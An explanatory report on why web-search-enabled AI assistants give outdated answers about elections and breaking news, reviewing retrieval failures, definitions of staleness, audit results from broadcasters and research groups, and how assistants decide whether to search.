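# Why search-grounded AI assistants give outdated answers about unfolding events

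## How a search-grounded assistant answers, and what makes an answer stale

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot that can fetch web pages and write its answer from them. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode can all do this. The general method of giving a language model fetched text to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It helps a model answer questions about events that happened after its training ended. Even so, assistants with web access sometimes give facts about current events that are no longer true. Many recorded cases involve elections, because voters ask about them and officials publish the right answers, which makes the errors easy to prove.

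*Generative AI and elections* (2023), an investigation by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics of how Microsoft's Bing Chat handled one Swiss and two German elections, includes one such case. On 9 September 2023, six weeks before the Swiss federal election of 22 October, researchers asked Bing Chat in English which candidates were running for the two chambers of parliament, the National Council and the Council of States. It gave the right election date but said the candidates "are not yet announced" and pointed to the official election portal for more on deadlines and procedures. The answer included five links: Wikipedia, the news site swissinfo and three pages of the government portal ch.ch, one of them with an address ending in "all-the-candidates-for-parliament".

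The candidates were public by then. ElectionGuide, a reference site, gives the nomination deadlines as a Monday in August for cantons with proportional representation and 4 September for cantons with plurality voting. Twelve days before the researchers asked their question, The Swiss Times' *So far 5908 women and men are running for the National Council* (2023) gave a running count of 5,908 candidates. Microsoft has since renamed Bing Chat, and newer models have long replaced GPT-4, the model it ran on, but the process for answering a question is broadly the same.

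### From question to answer

The first step is deciding whether to search. Live search uses computing power and slows the reply, so companies use automatic routing based on the wording and context of the prompt. They do not disclose how this routing works, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Without a search, the model relies on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. This memory covers little or nothing after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data largely ends. For example, a model with a cutoff in spring 2023 would have learned plenty about the coming Swiss election but would not have seen any official lists. If the router skips the search, an answer of "not yet announced" reflects how things stood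 that spring.

CJR describes a case where this seems to have been the problem. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a version of ChatGPT with a cutoff of September 2024 denied that it had happened. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web when asked the same question and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the first answer was most likely wrong because ChatGPT didn't search.

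If the assistant searches, it first turns the question into a search query. A query with the wrong year, or one about how to stand for parliament rather than who is standing, brings back pages that officials wrote before anyone had registered. The search engine looks through its index, a stored copy of the web, not the live web. If that copy dates from July, or leaves out the sites that list the candidates, the search can't find their names.

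Gaps of the second kind can be deliberate. The Canadian Press' *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots* (2026) explains that many Quebec news outlets block chatbots from their websites, so their reports could not feed into answers about the October 2026 provincial election. McGill University researchers found that chatbots gave voters false and outdated information during that campaign. An estimated 40 per cent of Quebec voters had asked a chatbot about the election, according to testimony in The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026). That estimate covers everyone who asked, whether or not the answer was accurate.

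The search engine then ranks the pages it has found, and many systems add re-ranking, a second pass that reorders the results before the model reads them. The model reads only a limited number of them, so a fresh list of candidates that ranks below a handful of older explainers may go unread.

The model then has to compare the results with each other and with what it learned in training, and it can repeat the older version even when the results include the newer one. It can also misjudge what a page covers. One of the ch.ch links in the Swiss answer led to a page for Appenzell Ausserrhoden, and ch.ch's *Candidates for Parliament* lists the two Appenzells among the few cantons with no official registration procedure. Mistaking that canton's missing candidate list for the whole country's would explain the sentence Bing Chat produced, but nobody can confirm that this happened.

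Last, the model writes its answer. It might have been fair to report the search results as "These pages do not list the candidates." Writing "The candidates are not yet announced" makes a claim about events in Switzerland when the model has only failed to find the names.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process more compactly. It divides failures into pre-retrieval (a bad query), retrieval (a good query that returns no page with the answer) and post-retrieval (a returned page has the answer, but the model still gets it wrong). In its notation, a question q carries a time constraint τ, such as "the latest". In round i, the model issues a query sᵢ and receives a set of documents Dᵢ = R(sᵢ) from the retriever R. After T rounds, the evidence is the union of D₁ to D_T, each document d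 has a timestamp t(d), and the model must derive an answer that fits τ. The rounds end when the model treats the evidence as sufficient or runs out of budget. Old pages therefore cause more trouble than they would in a single-pass search, because a clear, confidently worded page from July can end the search before the model issues a second query.

It is seldom clear from a wrong answer which step produced it. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics put one German question to Bing Chat thirteen times, asking who was running in the 2023 state election in Hesse. On 21 August it named Volker Bouffier for the Christian Democrats, though he had retired from politics more than a year before. On 24 August it gave the correct candidates, but a week later it again gave outdated ones, different from the first. The correct names were online throughout, so neither missing information on the web nor the model's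 fixed memory is enough to explain the pattern. Something that varied from run to run must have played a part, whether the search results or the randomness in how the model generates text.

### What counts as stale

If a statement p is true from time t₁ until time t₂, that period is its validity interval. When someone asks about p at time t, an answer that presents p as current is correct if t₁ ≤ t < t₂ and stale if t ≥ t₂. The interval usually ends through supersession, when a newer statement replaces p.

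In the Swiss case, t₂ depends on what "not yet announced" means. If it means that no names were public, the statement was outdated by 8 August, when Geneva had already released provisional lists naming 251 National Council candidates, as reported in The Swiss Times' *251 Women and Men are Candidates for the National Council* (2023). If it means only that the list of National Council candidates was incomplete, the statement could have remained true until nominations closed on 4 September. Bing Chat gave its answer on 9 September, so it was outdated on either reading. The answer was also a denial, meaning that it asserted that something had not happened.

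The validity interval is easy to confuse with a page's publication date. If an author was right on the day of writing, that day falls between t₁ and t₂, but the date doesn't show when t₂ is, and the author usually couldn't have known. A page from 2019 may still be correct, while one dated this week may repeat a claim that expired two years ago. Hu and colleagues build test documents that put an outdated claim under a recent date.

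A statement can also be true during more than one interval. Arizona gives voters a few days after an election to "cure" a ballot signature that officials cannot match. The law used to allow five business days for elections that included a federal office. A later act changed this to five calendar days, but only for the election cycles from 2024 to 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six assistants on the deadline in June 2026, and all except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the older rule. Those answers were stale at the time, but could become correct again once the temporary provision lapses.

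In the same study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used a separate code for outdated answers, which present a previous election's logistics or the old version of a recently changed law as current. Other codes cover answers that are wrong without being outdated, including those with invented requirements, and answers that are essentially right but omit something a voter needs. The distinction matters because a fresher index may fix outdated answers but will do little to stop a model from making things up.

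An invented claim was never true, so it cannot have become stale. When the Washington Post had six chatbots write voter guides for the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that was not on that year's ballot, according to *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). An incomplete answer leaves out information, though what it includes may be correct. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that in January and February 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries correctly named some candidates for state offices but missed others. The problem was worst in Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and filings were still coming in.

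Some errors are hard to classify. A list of candidates that omits someone who entered the race last week is incomplete if the answer presents it as a partial list, but stale if the answer presents it as the full list and it was complete two weeks ago. Other answers invent something from an outdated premise. Google's AI Mode said that the Maryland congressman Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger in 2026, although he had announced in January that he was retiring. That contest never took place, but the answer rested on a premise that used to be true, that Hoyer held the seat and had not said he would leave it. In June 2026, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. De la Fuente and colleagues count this as inaccurate rather than outdated because the 2026 election was never set for that date. Election Day did fall on 4 November in 2025, however, so the model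 may have combined the old day with the new year.

Categories designed for other purposes can hide stale answers. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics discuss the "not yet announced" replies under evasive answers, alongside refusals and changes of subject, rather than under factual errors. This grouping is understandable because the voter gets no names. But a false "not yet announced" may persuade people that there is nothing to look for, whereas after a refusal they know they still have to look.

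### Facts that change never, slowly or quickly

How likely an answer is to go stale depends first on the kind of fact. Some facts never change, such as the Swiss People's Party winning 53 National Council seats in 2019, and parametric memory is adequate for these. Some change over years. Minnesota used to require that the witness on an absentee ballot be a registered voter in the state or a notary, but since 2024 any adult US citizen can be the witness. Others, such as opinion polls or the count on election night, change by the day or the hour.

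Facts that change slowly are easier to get wrong than they seem. A question about the latest poll obviously needs a search, but one about witness rules seems to have a settled answer, and the old rule has had years to spread across the web. In the June 2026 tests, the assistants frequently gave Minnesota's old witness requirement.

Status facts, which describe how far an event has got, such as who is standing, who holds an office or whether a vote has taken place, fit none of these classes well. For scheduled events, they stay the same for months, change almost completely within days, and then stay the same again. Geneva had published provisional candidate lists by 8 August 2023, and the Chancellerie d'Etat de Genève (2023) dated its final list 14 August. By 28 August the national count of candidatures was 5,908. Four weeks later the official figure, in the Federal Statistical Office's *Another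 record number of candidatures* (2023), was 5,909.

Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told Schaul and Duncan that chatbots can struggle where information changes rapidly, but that who is running is among the things that "aren't changing that fast". That is true for most of the year, and the Swiss count in September 2023, with one more candidate in a month, supports it. But it isn't true in the weeks around a filing deadline. The low average rate of change is part of the problem, because a system tuned to it is unlikely to search again during the two weeks when it needs to.

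West's point does have force in another way, because the bursts come on dates that officials publish well in advance. An assistant that had the current date and the 4 September deadline could have worked out on 9 September that "not yet announced" was almost certainly wrong, even without finding any names. Bing Chat's answer offered the voter more information about the deadlines, although the last one had passed five days earlier.

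Old pages also cause problems. In the months before nominations close, officials and journalists write at length about how to stand, when to register and who might run. All of this can be accurate when published, but hardly anyone takes it down afterwards, and much of it doesn't state the year. A copy of the ch.ch candidates page from August 2025 still referred to "this year's candidates", although its cantonal pages covered the 2023 election and members of parliament serve four-year terms. A person would probably notice the mismatch after a click or two. A model that receives only the extracted sentence has much less context for noticing it, which is one reason de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check their own sites for stale pages, outdated PDFs and material from earlier elections that is still online.

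## How often deployed assistants give outdated answers

Only one of the main audits of AI assistants from 2025 and 2026 counts outdated answers separately from other errors. In it, de la Fuente and colleagues classed 6 per cent of English answers to ordinary voter questions as outdated, though the figure for one of the six models was 20 per cent. Most other audits report error rates between 20 and 36 per cent, but these rates also include misquotations, inventions and plain mistakes, so they can't show how common outdated answers are. Those audits do show which questions tend to produce outdated answers, and how much the results depend on how researchers ask.

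### Questions about the news

The broadest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on ones audiences had asked, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists at each broadcaster graded the answers, 2,709 in all. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both.

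The journalists found a significant accuracy problem in 20 per cent of the answers, with rates for the four assistants ranging from 18 to 22 per cent. The study's more widely quoted figure of 45 per cent covers significant problems of any kind, including missing or irrelevant sources. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but does not count it separately, so its share of the 20 per cent is unknown.

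Many of its examples concern who holds an office. In the last days of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope. He had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also referred to Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after both had left those posts, and Gemini did the same with a former Belgian justice minister. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and omitted the one held a month before the question.

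Some of these outdated answers contained or cited the newer information. Copilot named Francis as pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini described Donald Trump's return to office as a possibility while citing a White House page that showed it had already happened. In other cases the source was old. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

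The results for individual questions fit the idea that changing facts are harder. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47 per cent of answers about the Myanmar death toll, against 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU notes that the assistants struggled with fast-moving stories even when the facts had settled by the time the question was asked. The Finnish broadcaster Yle suggested that this happens because assistants combine articles from different days into one account. A death toll from the second day of a disaster stays online alongside the final one. Speed of change can't explain all of the difference, though. The highest rate, 48 per cent, was for the question of whether Trump was starting a trade war, which calls for judgement as well as current facts.

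Two features of the study's design make these rates hard to apply to everyday use. First, every prompt began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Few people would type that, and it may have steered the assistants into one outlet's archive, which could explain why a 2006 article came up. Second, the graders, who decided whether an answer had "some" or "significant" problems, worked for organisations that want AI companies to give publishers more control over their content. That doesn't make their judgements wrong, and the errors about popes and chancellors are beyond dispute.

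A similar BBC test in December 2024 gives a rough idea of the trend. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems in the BBC's samples fell from 31 to 25 per cent in about six months. Gemini improved most, from 46 to 25 per cent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate how much the technology had improved. The samples were also small, at 362 and 237 answers.

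### Questions about how to vote

De la Fuente and colleagues collected answers from six AI models in mid-June, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published their study in September 2026. The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and put each question once to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search available. This produced 1,800 answers, half of them in English. The researchers also collected 600 answers to leading questions about election fraud and similar claims, but graded these on a different scale that had no category for outdated information.

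Before grading, the researchers used official sites to compile a full reference answer to each question, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model compared each response with the reference and flagged possible problems. Seven analysts then assigned the codes by hand, and analysts independently checked a sample of 300. This is more careful than most audits. The reference answers matter especially for staleness, because a grader who doesn't know that a law changed last year will mark the old rule as correct.

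Seventy-one per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were right on the main point but left out something a voter needed, 6 per cent were outdated, and 6 per cent were wrong for other reasons. About half of the answers with false information were therefore outdated.

The 6 per cent is an average over models with very different rates. Each model gave 150 English answers, so DeepSeek's 20 per cent comes to about 30 outdated answers, more than half of the roughly 54 from all six models. The other five models averaged about 3 per cent. These counts are approximate because they are based on rounded percentages.

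DeepSeek gave dates from the 2024 election 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses. Sonnet 4.6 made the first error nine times and the second three times. Treating 2026 as 2025 looks more like a mistake about today's date than about election law. An assistant that makes this mistake can get any question about a deadline wrong, even when it has found the right page.

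However, DeepSeek was not the least accurate model overall. GPT-5.5 led, with 89 per cent of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini at 84 per cent. The other four ranged from 61 per cent for Muse Spark to 66 per cent for Grok. Models with similar overall scores can therefore fail in different ways, so a ranking by accuracy is a poor guide to which assistant is most likely to give outdated answers.

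The worst results came from four questions, on each of which seven to nine of the twelve answers (six models, two languages) were outdated or otherwise false. Two concerned Arizona's signature deadline and Minnesota's witness rule, both described above. The third asked whether Pennsylvania would notify voters about mistakes on a mail ballot. In at least one language, every model gave the outdated answer that officials could reject a ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A 2025 court ruling had ended that practice. The fourth was about Ohio voters who miss the deadline for changing their address, and the answers mostly oversimplified complicated rules.

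These changes were all months or years old by June 2026. Minnesota's dated from 2024, Arizona's deadline had applied since the 2024 cycle, and the Pennsylvania ruling was from the year before. The most recent change the study mentions is Arizona's decision in early 2026 to move its primary from 4 August to 21 July, which Muse Spark missed. Even a search engine running a few days or weeks behind the web would have held pages with the new rules, so the errors seldom happened because the news was too recent.

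De la Fuente and colleagues also take the Arizona scores, where no model got above 70 per cent and the best and worst were 23 points apart, as a sign that up-to-date information was hard for all the models to find. They think differences in the models' own abilities explain the wider gaps in Ohio, where scores ran from 30 to 83 per cent, and North Carolina, where they ran from 27 to 87. This is reasonable, but Gemini avoided the old signature deadline that the other five models gave, so at least one model could find the right answer.

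Spanish speakers got worse answers. The share that were accurate and complete fell from 71 to 55 per cent, and the share that were outdated or inaccurate rose from 12 to 18 per cent. Accuracy dropped for every model, from 89 to 82 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 64 to 40 per cent for DeepSeek. Missing details explain about 64 per cent of the overall decline, so most of it has little to do with outdated information. The study doesn't give a separate figure for outdated answers in Spanish.

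The choice of states probably raised the share of outdated answers. ISD picked the ten partly because their election rules had recently changed or were before the courts, and it warns against treating the results as a national average. In a state whose rules had not changed for a decade, an assistant could rely on old pages and still be accurate. The 6 per cent is best read as a rate for states where older information could be wrong.

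### Questions about who is running

ISD's questions covered how to vote but not the candidates. The most detailed evidence on candidates comes from States United, a US non-profit that tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in two rounds.

In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 answers in six states to three basic questions: how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was. They found factual errors in 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania to a longer list of questions that included who was running for governor, attorney general and secretary of state. They found no factual errors in those answers.

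ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about races for governor, 35.7 per cent for attorney general and 28.6 per cent for secretary of state. Google's summaries did so in 44.4 per cent of answers for governor and 42.9 per cent for each of the other two offices. These percentages appear to come from small samples. The figures for governor are consistent with 16 of 18 ChatGPT answers and 4 of 9 Google answers, so two or three different answers would have changed Google's rate substantially.

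Both results can be true because the researchers graded accuracy and completeness separately. An answer was inaccurate if it contained a false claim that they could check, and incomplete if it failed to cover the question, for instance by omitting a known candidate. A list that was complete in December but omitted everyone who declared in January would count as incomplete and would not raise the error rate. The researchers did not record whether the assistants presented such lists as complete, so readers can't tell from the data which lists were outdated and which were only partial. The error rate of zero therefore means that the assistants named real candidates and gave correct dates, but their lists may still have been outdated.

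Google's zero also has another explanation. Around 2 February, partway through the second round, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. These responses contained nine words of text, too few to include an error such as a wrong filing deadline. The fall in ChatGPT's error rate is better evidence of progress, though the two rounds covered different states and questions.

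The differences between states suggest that changes in the candidate field are one cause of incomplete answers, though the study can't separate this effect from that of the field's size. Lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in every Arizona answer, 77.8 per cent of Michigan answers and 44.4 per cent of Pennsylvania answers. Arizona's field was large and still growing, and a long list is harder to reproduce in full than a short one, even if it never changes.

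The evidence suggests that this weakness can be fixed, although States United calls it structural because assistants retrieve information periodically while candidate lists change all the time. Election offices keep official filing records, but the assistants almost never linked to a state election site when answering candidate questions. ChatGPT instead cited Wikipedia, between five and seven times per answer on average. An assistant that read the official filings when asked a question might do much better, and States United itself recommends that companies connect their assistants to those records.

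Shortly before the midterms, Schaul and Duncan ran a much larger test than States United's. They asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. Their overall rates concern congressional districts, which determine the candidates a voter can choose between. The chatbots didn't say which district the address was in 48 per cent of the time. When they did, they were wrong 22 per cent of the time, so about 11 per cent of all the guides placed the voter in the wrong district.

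The 48 per cent figure is the share of guides that named no district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article on the findings, gave it in its summary as the top rate at which chatbots got basic information wrong. Leaving out the district is a failure, since every voter had a House race on the ballot, but it doesn't misinform anyone about which race is theirs.

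The Post's figures also don't show how many errors came from outdated information. A chatbot could put a voter in their old district because it used a map from before redistricting, or because it misjudged where the address lies on a current map. AI Mode's claim about Steny Hoyer rested on an old premise, as described earlier, but Claude described a contest that had never existed. It told a Wyoming voter that Curt Meier faced Ana Cordova for the US Senate, when they were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

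Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites that AI tools had apparently produced. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing myvotega.com, a small test site whose owner has since corrected the page. A preference for recent sources would not have prevented this error, because new pages can be wrong from the day they are published.

Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of the errors and had paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data, which does not explain how AI Mode came to give the Hoyer answer. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not reply.

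OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies official voting information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes its arrangement as covering registration, voting locations and other logistics. That should help with the kind of question ISD asked, but less with lists of candidates, where States United found the largest gaps. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June tests may have been too early to show the full benefit.

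Outside the United States, the evidence on candidates is thinner. *Electoral Hallucinations*, by the British think tank Demos, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. It found factual errors in 34.1 per cent of responses, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. These included a wrong election date, wrong advice on voter ID, an invented candidate and two invented scandals. The date and the ID advice could have come from an earlier election or from one with different rules, but the overall error rate doesn't show whether they did. Replika is also an awkward inclusion in the average, because it is a companion app that few people would use to look up facts.

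### Why the figures cannot be pooled

A failure rate depends on which answers count as failures, so the figures of 6, 20, 22 and 34 per cent cannot be combined to conclude that assistants are out of date about a fifth of the time. In the ISD data, three different failure rates are correct for the same 900 English answers: 6 per cent if only outdated answers count, 12 per cent if all false answers count and 29 per cent if incomplete answers count too.

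Some audits combine even more kinds of failure in one figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90 per cent failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". An answer could fail on bias or source selection alone, so the 90 per cent may include answers whose facts were all correct and up to date.

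Error rates also depend on how often an assistant answers. In the Post's test, ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts because they usually did not name one. The EBU recorded refusals for only 0.5 per cent of its 3,113 questions. It cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later as they adopted live search. A chatbot that once declined to discuss an election and now answers from an old page will show a higher error rate, even if its knowledge has not got worse.

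Results also depend on whether researchers test a model through its consumer app or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model directly. Before three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch sent questions to Gemini through its API, and between 45 and 60 per cent of the answers were inaccurate. People using Gemini in a browser were unlikely to see these answers, because the consumer version blocked election questions very effectively. Consumer apps may also have instructions, filters and election features that the API lacks. ISD used APIs for five of its six models but typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, so its results for Muse Spark are not strictly comparable with the rest. The EBU, States United and the Post all tested the products the public uses, which makes their results more realistic but harder to reproduce.

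Chance also affects these rates. ISD asked each model each question once per language, and Bing Chat's shifting answers about Hesse show that a single run proves little. Even if every answer were an independent draw, DeepSeek's 30 outdated answers out of 150 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That is narrow enough to distinguish DeepSeek from the others, which averaged 3 per cent, but differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

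The wording of a question can change the result more than chance does. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When ISD asked directly about this rule, 10 out of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 out of 36 did. An audit that asked only narrow questions would have made the same models look much better informed.

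Finally, the products change during testing, sometimes because of it, so anyone who repeats a test a week later may not be testing the same product. Google switched from summaries to lists of links midway through States United's second round, then went back to summaries on some days. After the Post contacted the companies, OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots respond to requests for voter guides.

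## Deciding whether to search and what to search for

The election rules that assistants most often got wrong in the ISD test had changed months or years earlier, so pages with the new rules were online. The assistants may have made these errors because they never searched for those pages. Most of these products don't run a search for every question. Each time, either the main model or a router, which is separate software that sorts questions before the main model sees them, decides whether the model can answer from memory.

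### What the companies disclose

In the versions for developers, the model usually decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and details about people, organisations or products that might have changed. It answers questions about established facts, mathematics or basic science from memory. Developers can make Claude search more or less readily through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's question. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model also decides in the main interface, but an older interface, Chat Completions, always searches before answering.

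The hard part is knowing what "might have changed". Minnesota's witness rule, for example, looks like an established fact.

The companies disclose less about their consumer apps. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also select Search themselves. Anthropic publishes some of its apps' instructions in *System prompts*, but the only version given for current models is one used in some chats with web search turned off. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison by elvec1o, shows a new section called "search_first" at the top of Claude's behaviour rules in April 2026. If that is accurate, Anthropic probably wanted Claude to search more readily.

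Companies also save money by searching less. In 2025 Anthropic charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual rate for the text that the model reads in the results. A service that answers a million questions a day would pay $10,000 a day in search fees if it searched once for each. The results can also be long. In a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches once for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and processes 6,039 tokens (words or parts of words) of input.

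Searching also takes time. An earlier version of OpenAI's developer page described a fast kind of search that passes the user's question straight to the search tool. In a slower kind, a reasoning model reads the results and decides whether to search again. The slower kind has more chances to recover from a poor first search, but the user waits longer.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces seized Maduro early on Saturday 3 January 2026, and he arrived in New York the same day, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) recorded. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked AI assistants about the seizure. ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Google did not, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

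ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity's answer, which CJR quotes from Wired, also denied the capture, saying that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and suggesting that claims to the contrary came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

Knowledge cutoffs alone don't explain these answers. This version of ChatGPT had a cutoff 16 months before the raid, but it could search the web. Claude and Google's assistant also rely on models with cutoffs, and they got the news right that morning. Wired called the answers "expected behavior" given the models' cutoffs, which is a fair description of a model working without search.

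ChatGPT searched and answered correctly when the Tow Center repeated Wired's prompt on 5 January. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had failed to decide to search when Wired used the prompt, and they call this a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question needs it.

The retest is strong evidence that the cutoff was not the real obstacle. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT ran no search on 3 January, because other things changed in those two days. There was far more coverage by Monday. PolitiFact's fact-check of images of the capture, for example, cites 4 January reports by Reuters on the legal debate at the United Nations and by ABC on plans to prosecute Maduro. A search on Saturday morning might have found mostly older pages about US threats and sanctions. OpenAI could also have adjusted ChatGPT after Wired's article, and a single retest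 can't rule out chance. Claude and Google answered correctly, which makes a lack of coverage a less likely explanation, but the companies may use different indexes.

ChatGPT could also get the story wrong after finding the news. On 5 January, the Indian outlet Republic World (2026) described an answer in which ChatGPT drew on news reports of the capture but treated them as speculative and rejected the premise. In that case, the model's memory may have overridden the search results. The simplest explanation for the answer Wired received is still that ChatGPT didn't search, but confirming this would require OpenAI's logs.

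Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". It therefore spent less computing power on the answer, which could have drawn on old data. This is plausible, because on any earlier day the question would have rested on a false claim. The words "as of late 2025" also suggest that Perplexity had fairly recent information, whether from a search or from a newly trained model. If so, the faulty decision may have been about how much effort to spend rather than whether to search. Such a filter is most likely to fail when accuracy matters most, because a question about an astonishing event looks much like a question about a hoax.

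### Answers without citations

In the ISD test, some answers to ordinary voter questions cited no sources, and De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably answered these questions without searching. Only about a third of the uncited answers were complete, compared with 71 per cent of all English answers and 55 per cent of all Spanish ones. Among Spanish answers without citations, fewer than one in ten were complete.

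That is likely, but a missing citation doesn't prove it. OpenAI's help page says only that ChatGPT's answers "may include citations" after a search. Weaker models might also omit both sources and details, whether or not they search. If the figure of one third covers both English and Spanish, English answers without citations must have been complete more often than that, and the generally poorer answers in Spanish partly explain the low overall figure. Incomplete answers also aren't necessarily outdated.

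Skipped searches may have affected Spanish speakers more than English speakers. When ISD asked leading questions about election fraud and similar claims, about 3 per cent of English answers had no citations, compared with one in six Spanish answers. ISD did not report this comparison for ordinary questions, where the accuracy gap between the two languages was much larger.

ISD's software recorded whether each of the five models it tested through an API had run a search. The published study doesn't compare answers that used a search with answers that didn't, but researchers could request ISD's full datasets and make that comparison. Asking the models the same questions with search switched off would test more directly how much searching helps.

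### Why a model cannot easily tell that a fact has expired

A simple calculation shows what a good decision would require. Suppose that a fact changes λ times a year on average, and that Δ years have passed since the model's information was current. If changes come at random, the probability that the fact has changed is 1 − e^(−λΔ). A search is worthwhile if

(1 − e^(−λΔ)) × L > c

where L is the harm from an outdated answer and c is the cost of searching. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, λ is 0.25. If the model's information is 16 months old, Δ is 1.33 and the probability of a change is about 28 per cent. At one cent per search, it is worth searching if an outdated answer would do more than about four cents' worth of harm.

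This illustration leaves out delay and the work of reading the results. But any sensible decision about whether to search depends on how old the model's information is and how fast the fact changes, and models estimate both poorly.

The age of a model's information is hard to judge because the model's stated cutoff can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on each version, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the date whose versions best matched the model's knowledge.

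For some models, the effective and stated cutoffs matched. But RedPajama's knowledge most resembled the 2019 version of Wikipedia, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. Using March 2023 as the cutoff in the calculation above would make Δ almost four years too small.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers' tools for removing duplicates from training data also miss copies with small differences, so a model may be trained on several old versions of an article and only one new one.

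These models date from 2021 to early 2024, and developers may have improved their methods since. The problem was also specific to pages that people revise. Effective cutoffs matched the stated ones for New York Times articles, which generally aren't revised, though Cheng and colleagues could only test older models this way. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events from different periods and put Grok-4's cutoff at late 2024. Grok-4's refusals rose sharply at the same point as its accuracy fell, so it seems to have identified many events as too recent for its training data.

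That ability is less useful for status facts. When a question mentions an unfamiliar event, a model may detect that its memory is out of date. But "Who is the German chancellor?" contains nothing unfamiliar, so a model trained before May 2025 can answer from memory without any sign that the name it learned is outdated.

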